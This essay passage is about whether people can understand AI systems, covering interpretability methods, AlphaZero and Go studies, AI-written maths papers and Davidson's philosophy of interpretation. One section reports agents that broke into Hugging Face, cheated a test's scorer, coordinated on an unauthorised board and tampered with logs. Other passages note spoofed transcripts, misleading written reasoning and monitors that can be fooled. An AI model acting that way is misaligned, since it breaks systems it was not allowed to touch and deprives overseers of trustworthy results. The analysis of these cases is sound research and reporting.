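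However, the words their method produces are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Even in later layers, some lists of words make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these are noise, concepts that have no one-word name, or something meaningful they have failed to recognise. The method also gives only a list, so it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model connects them.

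### Do networks share our concepts?

Spiders, Spanish and last digits are all things that people think about, which may not be a coincidence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the models are all converging on the same statistical picture of the world.

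Researchers often test whether two models represent things similarly by comparing neighbours. Suppose one model processes 1,000 photographs and another processes their captions. For each photograph and its caption, researchers list its neighbours in each model, meaning the ten other items that the model represents most similarly. If the two lists for a dog on a beach share four items, the overlap is 40 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

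Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the apparent convergence was real. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because they have more layers to compare and researchers may report the best match. The check involves scrambling which items go together and measuring the similarity that remains, which must be spurious. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards similarity in the models' overall arrangement largely disappeared after correcting for this chance similarity. The trend towards having the same near neighbours survived, although the distances to those neighbours did not match across models.

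Researchers still disagree about convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can itself remove the overall trend, so they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and includes the human brain in that convergence, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to any inference from similar models to a single underlying reality.

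Similarity between models matters here only if it extends to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the common representation, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. Even if it does, the explanation may be more ordinary than the hypothesis suggests. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what the captions describe, so models trained on this material could become alike by learning our way of dividing up the world. That would still help us understand them, but we couldn't assume the same of a system that learned from other sources.

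Evidence from inside single models also favours shared concepts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the pattern for the English word "big" inside the model before it answered in Chinese. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "long", Claude gave the Chinese word for "long". Lindsey and colleagues found that features that work across several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the same difference appears in others, greater ability need not make models stranger.

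These methods are also better at finding familiar concepts than unfamiliar ones. A method that describes a model's activity in English words can find "spider" but works poorly for concepts English has no word for. Researchers tend to publish the examples they understand. The number of recognisable concepts they have found is therefore weak evidence of how many unrecognisable ones there are.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. No ordinary word means "a place where something ending in 6 and something ending in 9 add up to the next thing in the text", but a reader can learn that concept in a minute from the journal example. "Electron" was also once a new word, so the lack of a word is weak evidence that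 a concept is closed to us in McGinn's sense.

A new word is useful only if people can learn when it applies. If someone calls a feature "blick" and shows us 500 texts that activate it, we may learn to recognise the next one, as the volunteers who got feedback learned to recognise AI-generated prose. We would then have some predictive understanding of blick without knowing what it is for. If we still couldn't recognise blick after long practice with good tools, that would be some evidence that humans can't grasp the concept. Nobody has shown this for any feature, but such a concept would be difficult to tell from noise.

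### How much is left over

Researchers have begun to measure what their explanations miss. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. People or other models then label the entries, but any activity the autoencoder fails to rebuild is left unlabeled.

High scores on this test can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in the model Qwen-2.5-7B. About 99.89 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction, which is easy to rebuild. The remaining 0.11 per cent carried the rest of the content, and the autoencoders missed 33 per cent of it. Across all the models in the study, standard autoencoders missed between 12 and 33 per cent of this content.

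| Study | What the researchers measured | Share left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda and colleagues (small adding network) | Variance in the network's output scores | 5% |
| Lindsey and colleagues (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight | About 75% |
| Gurnee and colleagues (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | Two-step questions on which a swap had the predicted effect | 30% |
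| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (several models) | Variance in internal activity outside the dominant direction | 12–33% |

These figures measure different things, so we can't average them or say that people understand some overall percentage of a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same warning about the published figures it collects. The 75 per cent estimate is also informal. It comes from a remark by Lindsey and colleagues that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

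Variance also doesn't measure importance. In the clock network, the part the formula left out mostly hurt performance. In Claude, however, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into a reportable part, with 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the reportable part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. A missing 12 per cent could therefore be noise, or it could include the part that determines the answer.

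Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but it is unclear whether they could eventually explain everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the remaining error and found that the curve levels off above zero. They could not say why. This limit might come from something in the network that has no short description, which would support Yampolskiy's argument about compression, or from the way autoencoders work. A better method that reduced the error below this limit would settle the question, but no number of failed attempts could prove that the limit is permanent.

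### Explanations written by AI systems

A language model has far more patterns than people could label by hand, so researchers increasingly use other models to label them. One recent method, the natural language autoencoder, works without the dictionary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one copy of the model receives a pattern of internal activity and describes it in English. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the pattern. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original. The descriptions are readable and can suggest ideas that the researchers had not thought of.

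But the two copies can succeed even when the description is false. Suppose a pattern comes from a letter about a leaking boat, and the first copy writes "a letter about a leaking roof". If the second copy has learned that "leaking roof" stands for this pattern, it will still rebuild the pattern correctly. The description works like a cloakroom ticket, which gets you the right coat whether or not it says what the coat looks like. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection.

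*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. For each one, a model had to use the autoencoder's explanation to pick out the true account of a pattern from false ones. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the false accounts described other patterns. When they were fluent accounts of the same pattern with one, two or four false claims added, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations therefore identified the pattern reliably but were little help in checking whether claims about it were true.

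More training doesn't solve the problem. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the rate of verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading did not fall during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. A different training method kept the explanations useful and slowed the growth of these details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, but found that very long training could make explanations worse on some of their tests.

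These results partly fit Yampolskiy's prediction that one AI's explanations to another would be inaccurate or tied to a particular system's encoding. But the gain in predicting behaviour counts against the bleakest reading of his view, because a purely private code would not help an outsider predict anything.

When one model explains another, whether a person understands the result depends on what they can do with the explanation. If a researcher reads that Claude is relying on the idea of a spider, she can predict that replacing it with an ant will change the answer from 8 to 6, then test that prediction. If the test confirms the explanation, she understands that step as well as if she had discovered it herself. Someone who accepts the explanation without testing it knows less, because it may be true, but the model that wrote it is often wrong about details and the reader can't tell when.

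Researchers can check some explanations without an experiment. If an explanation claims that the text mentions a roof, they can read the text to see whether it does. They can also ask for explanations in cases where they already know the answer. Bazzani and Mossing test whether explanations reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't state, and whether they can show that a misleading hint influenced the model. A method that passes many such tests deserves some trust on cases that no one has checked, much as a thermometer does after giving correct readings in ice water and boiling water.

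That trust is weakest for patterns that no human concept fits, which is where we would most like to have it. The known cases involve hints, spiders and other things that people already have words for, so success on them may not carry over to these patterns. A model could describe one in a fluent sentence that is only the closest approximation English allows. We could still test whether we can use the sentence to predict what the network does. If we reliably could, we would have learned something about the pattern, even if the sentence left out whatever makes it strange.

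## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

People already had words for most of the patterns that interpretability researchers can name. If people could learn an idea that a machine had found first, that would be better evidence of what humans can grasp. Board games are a good place to look for this evidence, because programs have been far stronger than people for years and researchers can test a player's progress with new positions.

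### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Language models may share our concepts only because they learned from our writing, but that can't explain why AlphaZero shares them. AlphaZero did play by the same rules as people, though, and those rules may lead any strong player to notice when a king is in danger. A system that works on something people have never dealt with might share fewer of our concepts.

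In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for ideas that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

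To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with one it had considered and rejected. They represented the concept as a list of weights, v, and required that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at that step of the chosen and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that met this requirement, they looked for one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

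One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched had 16,384 numbers, but suppose a layer had only three. Over two steps, these are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1) in the chosen line, and (4, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 1) in the rejected line. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line scores of 5 and 6 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2, so the middle number is enough to tell the lines apart.

The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because these should reveal things AlphaZero learned late in training. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The search produced many candidates, which then had to pass two filters.

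The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. For the concepts that passed, it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

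The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could rebuild its weights more accurately from the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

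| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't the waste it seems to be. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn has advanced, but is lost if it hasn't.

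A club player can follow that explanation, although it took AlphaZero to find the move. It is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. He or she seems to have learned from examples something that nobody can yet state as a rule, much as people might learn to recognise "blick" without being able to define it.

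### How much the chess study can show

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues give that average a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved it) of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles and the net gain was 11, so with eight rises and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably not pure luck, but it is much less certain than a standard error of 0.12 would make it.

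The grandmasters may have improved because they learned the particular concepts, or simply because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players at this level look for surprising ideas anyway. A control group could have shown which explanation was right. Other grandmasters could have studied equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that had no concept in common, then taken the same final test. The researchers made a comparison of this kind with their networks, but the article describes none with people.

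The filters also removed any concept that the pupil network could not learn. The grandmasters never saw those concepts, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6 per cent figure doesn't estimate the share they couldn't learn either, because many of the candidates were probably worthless, such as those that fitted only one position, and the pupil at that stage was a network rather than a person.

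The two falls also don't show that those concepts were beyond the grandmasters. Each had a fixed amount of time and could not try out a move to see how AlphaZero would answer it. Schut and colleagues suggest removing both limits in future studies, so that a player who wonders why White didn't take the pawn could take it and see AlphaZero's reply.

The experiment supports the modest claim that very good players can learn, from a few examples, at least some ideas that a machine found without human help and that do not seem to occur in human games. The players did this without looking inside the network, but they depended on researchers who had.

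### Go players before and after

Professional Go players have had years to learn from stronger programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to help judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

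This evidence is historical rather than experimental, and Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" led players to break with tradition. No other change in Go at that time seems to explain the improvement as well. But better moves don't always come from better understanding. A professional who memorises an opening that a program often plays will play it well without knowing why it is good, and a program that grades the game will rate those moves highly. The player's understanding is tested when the opponent leaves the memorised line and the player has to work out a reply.

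Playing like a program is also different from knowing how it judges a position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, which beats professionals and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

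A player captures a group of connected stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. The trick is to let KataGo form a large ring-shaped group, which it does not defend until it is too late. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it still lost 72 per cent of the games.

Wang and colleagues say these failures are quite different from human mistakes, which suggests that KataGo judges the safety of a group differently than people do. One possible explanation resembles Bakker's account of humans. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it may rely on a cue that indicated safety well enough in those games but fails when a group closes into a ring. Such rings were presumably rare in those games, so training would have done little to correct this heuristic.

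The weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* reports that a retrained opponent then won 65 per cent of its games against one of the updated versions. After further additions, another opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against a later version that searched much more deeply. These opponents win less often than the original did, so the training has helped.

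Human experts can carry out the original trick without a computer and consistently beat several superhuman programs. They have learned to predict when a stronger player will fail, even if they cannot explain what goes wrong inside it. People needed tools here too, because Wang and colleagues found the trick by training a program to look for it. This case counts against the idea that no human community can understand such a system, but it does not help someone relying on intuition alone.

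### A correct proof and a reason

A mathematical proof can convince people that a result is true without showing them why. This can limit what they learn from a stronger system even in mathematics, where we might expect them to learn the most because a proof should explain its result.

For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof goes step by step. The next odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, so if the first n add up to n², the first n + 1 add up to n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The rule holds for 1, so it holds for every number after it. Another proof starts with a picture of n² coins laid out in a square. Adding a row along the top, a column down one side and a coin in the corner where they meet takes 2n + 1 coins and makes the next larger square. Both proofs are correct, but many people feel that they see why the rule is true only when they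 picture the coins.

The proof of the four-colour theorem, which Tymoczko and Teller disagreed about, contains the same division. The plan is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. The proof shows that this map would have to contain at least one configuration from a long list, and that any of these configurations would let us construct an even smaller map that needs five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. But people can't take in the list, which Appel and Haken left to their computer.

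Tymoczko's 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" illustrates the worry with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon proves many results in the ordinary way. Later he starts announcing results without written proofs, saying that he has checked the proofs but they are too long to write out. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is. On his view, we know the four-colour theorem partly by experience, as we know the results of a laboratory experiment.

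Proof assistants have since made that evidence much stronger. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step against fixed rules. If Simon submitted his proofs in Lean, the Martians would no longer have to trust his memory or honesty, but they would still have to check that he had proved the right thing. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, because no such number exists. Real theorems can have similar faults that are much harder to notice, such as assumptions that conflict or definitions that differ from the ones mathematicians normally use.

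### Seven hundred papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These form 372 groups of related results and include claimed solutions to famous problems. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but that group has not endorsed the findings.

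Mathematicians have had little time to respond, and the clearest rejections so far came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. This is a small share of the 722 papers, but a day is not long enough to find subtle mistakes, so we still know little about how many remain. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The chance of a faulty step in those is very small, but readers of the rest have to rely on human checking, which has barely started.

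Understanding is further behind. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". His complaint was about how this one paper was written, and a badly written proof may still contain a good idea that an editor or a patient colleague can bring out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited one of the main papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read, and that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups.

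A little more is known about an earlier result, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The company's system found that they can, because a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations stop making sense. Quanta Magazine reports that a check in Lean has given mathematicians confidence in the proof, which still faces further scrutiny. According to OpenAI's account, reported by Scientific American, the method was similar to that of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, but the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by completely different means.

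The mathematicians and OpenAI disagree about whether the mathematicians' work influenced the result. If it did, the similarity is no evidence of how the model works on its own. If it did not, a machine and two people reached similar ideas independently, which would suggest that at least some of the machine's mathematics is close to ours. Either way, experts who already know the human method have a good starting point for reading the machine's proof. The Euler proof would be a better test of whether people can follow a machine's work when no human has done something similar first.

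### Too long to read, or too hard to understand

A person who has not understood a proof may lack the time or the ability, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose each of the 719 remaining papers takes one specialist a month to check. One person able to check them all would need about 60 years, but 719 specialists could finish in a month. Such a backlog depends on how many mathematicians there are and how they spend their time, so it isn't evidence about the limits of human minds.

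Some proofs are hard to understand even for experts who spend years on them. Stuff gives the example of a claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which runs to more than 500 pages. Mathematicians made some progress with it, but they took six years to understand it well enough to identify possible flaws. A person wrote the proof, so difficulty on this scale doesn't require an alien mind.

If experts had the proof, the Lean file and plenty of time, and agreed that every step was correct, but for years none of them could explain the idea to a student, shorten the argument or use it to prove anything else, that would be much better evidence of a real inability than a pile of unread papers. It still would not prove that the idea was permanently out of reach, since someone cleverer might come along.

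The most practical of these tests is whether people can use an idea elsewhere. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work. The company has an interest in saying so, but mathematicians publish their work, so anyone competent can check whether it builds on the model's idea or only cites it.

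People may also stop trying to understand because they no longer need to. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI that solves problems to machines that lift your weights for you at the gym, so that nobody gets stronger. Tao is still fairly hopeful. Willison (2026) describes Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up a problem and people take the creative parts. Perhaps no one person would understand the whole proof, but the group might, as with an airliner.

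### What 1,200 agents were after

In chess and mathematics, we know what the system is trying to do. AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and people sometimes have to infer their aims from what they do. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board.

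Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's account. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages at more than 70,000 and the number of agents that took part in the attack at 700.

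The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's earlier account, in which the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then worked together for several days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

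This sequence fits METR's explanation better. An agent that only lacks the answers has little reason to study the scorer, because correct answers will pass, but one that has a way to cheat and expects the scorer to reject it needs to know what the scorer checks. Similarly, a student who had found a way to copy might want to know how examiners detect copying. The explanation relies on ordinary beliefs and desires, so a reader who knows nothing about neural networks can follow it. Whether the agents really had beliefs and desires is a separate question, and METR puts the word "motives" in quotation marks.

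The explanation also fits the group better than it fits any particular agent. About 500 agents did not take part in the attack. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes one that refused and called what another agent seemed to be doing malicious. That reason is as easy to understand as the others' apparent aim, but neither explains how training produced such different responses in the same situation. METR wants future investigations to examine how motives arise from training, which would require mechanistic understanding as well as a plausible story.

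Time was also a serious constraint. If all three investigators had done nothing but read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message, so they must have searched, sampled or relied on software. More people or a longer visit could have recovered anything they missed for lack of time, so that material was not beyond their understanding. Some readers criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access, another obstacle unrelated to the strangeness of the agents' minds.

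The records themselves may be false, which is a more awkward problem. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigator can understand every sentence of a false record and still be wrong about what happened. The reasoning a model writes out as it works can mislead investigators in the same way, because it may be as inaccurate as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

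Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. If a system has to write down the steps of a long plan to carry it out, a person who reads them will probably see the plan. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, and judged that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It also found that the monitoring systems in use caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be fooled. Written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what newer models are doing.

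Investigators can still compare what agents write with what they do, as people do with a witness they doubt. The agents' days of work on the scorer would be evidence of their aim even if none of them had written about it. But this method works best after a system has acted, and anyone trying to stop an intrusion needs to know the aim beforehand.

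## Consequences for the philosophy of mind

METR's investigators made sense of the agents at Hugging Face by asking what the agents wanted and what they expected the scorer to do. This was easier because the agents wrote to each other in English and had a familiar goal, passing a test. A future system might not use a human language or have a goal that people recognize. If nobody could ever say what it wanted or believed, philosophers would disagree about whether it had a mind.

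### A mind that nobody could interpret

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, by the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), argues that we cannot make sense of the idea of creatures who divide up the world so differently that none of their thoughts has a counterpart in our language.

His argument rests on how people interpret one another. A ketch and a yawl are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the shorter mast stands. If a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl", either he has misjudged the boat or he uses the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We can't tell which from the remark alone. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we will probably decide that he uses the word differently, because that leaves him with sensible beliefs.

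We would face this problem with every word a complete stranger said. Davidson called working out a stranger's meanings and beliefs together "radical interpretation". Suppose she says "blan" whenever it rains and at no other time. We will take "blan" to mean that it is raining, but only because we assume that she can recognise rain. If she might be wrong about the weather every time, "blan" could just as well mean that the sun is out. Davidson wrote that "charity is forced on us", because we have to assume that she is right about most things before we can find out what she thinks about anything.

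This leaves little room for a totally alien way of thinking. Someone who says that aliens have one must mean that their sentences are mostly true but we can't translate them. Yet we normally translate a foreign sentence when we say what would make it true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is the translation. Davidson thought we have no other grasp of truth in a language. If only part of the alien language resists translation, we can describe the gap, but only by relying on the parts we have translated. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others' concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours. He didn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme of concepts, because he thought this claim makes no more sense than its opposite.

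Davidson considers a way round the argument. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. AI may give us a chain like this if people use a system they understand to explain one they don't. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If she told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood her.

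We could have better evidence than her word, though. Suppose that after each conversation with a Plutonian, she could build an engine she could not build before. Something useful must have passed between them, whether or not we could put it into English. Davidson could fairly reply that we would then share some truths with the Plutonian, since we could both tell a working engine from a broken one. So we might have reason to call something a mind even if we understood little of it, as long as we shared some truths with it.

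If Davidson's argument works, nobody could justify calling a totally uninterpretable system a thinker. Such a system might still be a thinker, unless being one requires being recognisable as one. Davidson separately argued for something close to this requirement, at least for belief. As *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) reports the argument, to believe something we must understand that we might be mistaken. For that, we must grasp that other people can have true or false beliefs about the same thing, which takes a shared language.

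On this view AlphaZero has no beliefs about chess, however well it plays. The view also implies that a dog barking up the wrong tree has no beliefs, which is hard to accept. When the dog hears the cat elsewhere and runs off, it seems to have corrected a mistake without having the concept of a mistake. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies examines several things Davidson could have meant by a concept of belief and tests his claim partly against evidence from developmental research.

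Roden defends the possibility that Davidson dismisses. He calls a descendant of humanity, biological or artificial, posthuman if it has broken away from the human social and technical world and acts independently. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) objects that "interpretable" has no definite meaning until we say who is doing the interpreting, just as "soluble" has none until we name the liquid. Gold dissolves in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid but not in water.

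If "interpretable" means interpretable by humans, it would be a strange coincidence if thought ended exactly where one species' abilities do. If it means interpretable by some possible being, the requirement excludes very little, because one posthuman might easily interpret another. Davidson could reply that any speaker of any language counts as an interpreter, since speakers can always learn to translate one another, but Roden denies that they can. His objection is strong against claims about which minds can exist. It is weaker against Davidson's point about evidence, because we have to decide whether to call the system a mind, and we can only use the interpreters we have.

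Roden also doubts that minds understand themselves very well. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he uses "dark phenomenology" to mean experience that affects how someone feels or acts without making her better able to describe it. For example, a person may see that one of two paint samples is slightly bluer, then be unable to pick it out a minute later. Roden's more ambitious example is time, which seems to flow without breaks. To check this, we would have to examine shorter and shorter stretches of experience, and our attention and memory aren't fine enough.

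Philosophers such as Edmund Husserl hoped to find, by attending carefully to experience, the features that any experience of a world must have. If much of our experience is dark, meaning that having it doesn't tell us its nature, this method can't fully describe even our own minds, and we shouldn't use it to set limits on posthuman ones. That removes one reason to expect posthumans to resemble us, but it doesn't stop us from studying them in other ways. For example, a psychologist can show someone hundreds of pairs of colours, count how many she tells apart and learn things about her colour vision that she could never have reported.

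In his 2013 essay, Roden imagines beings who think together in a shared "non-symbolic workspace". Their thinking is rich but uses no sentences, so they stop needing language and may lose the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. For example, two engineers might share a sense of how the load strains every beam of a bridge, instead of saying that the bridge will fail. If Davidson is right that belief requires language, they have no beliefs, yet it would be odd to say that they had stopped thinking about the bridge. The case makes it plausible that thought doesn't need sentences. But we could still interpret these minds, because we could work out much of what the engineers knew by seeing which beams they strengthened. Two neural networks that exchanged their internal activity instead of text would be a simple version of this, and researchers could record the exchange and experiment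 on it.

Roden comes closest to describing an uninterpretable agent with the "hyperplastic", a being that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the power to make more. He assumes that beliefs and desires depend on a body's physical state but that nobody can infer them from it. On that assumption, a hyperplastic could never work out what it would want after a change. Belief-desire psychology would therefore be useless to it, and probably to us in dealing with it.

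But a hyperplastic agent could instead test a change on a copy of itself and watch what happened. Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude and observed the effect without needing a general theory of belief. Such experiments would fail only if the agent changed so fast that every result was out of date. Roden accepts that such extreme hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and he offers the idea as a warning against narrow views of agency, not as a proof.

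### Whether beliefs and desires fit

Present AI systems are much easier to interpret than a hyperplastic, but philosophers disagree about whether to use belief-desire psychology to interpret them. On Dennett's approach, the intentional stance, this depends on whether ascribing beliefs and desires helps us predict their behaviour. That test alone could give beliefs to a thermostat, so Dennett adds a condition. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, treating a thing as a believer must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat fails this condition because "turns the heating on below 20°C" already covers everything it does. Nobody could predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish by following the electric currents, but we can predict that it will punish a blunder if we treat it as wanting to win.

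*AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, have beliefs and desires according to every viable theory like Dennett's, and according to some theories that define belief by how a thing is disposed to act. By contrast, *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that a language model contains any beliefs or feelings. It argues that the intentional stance misleads people because we instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation.

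The experiments on what users expect of chatbots showed that the instinct does mislead people. On Dennett's view, though, a failed prediction may only mean that we ascribed the wrong beliefs. Someone who learns how Claude adds 36 and 59 can stop trusting its account of the method and still correctly predict that it will try to give the right sum. So a user's mistake can't show that the model has no beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question in two, asking whether a model represents the world internally and whether it has dispositions to act. Either can exist without the other, and a map, for example, represents the world but has no dispositions to act.

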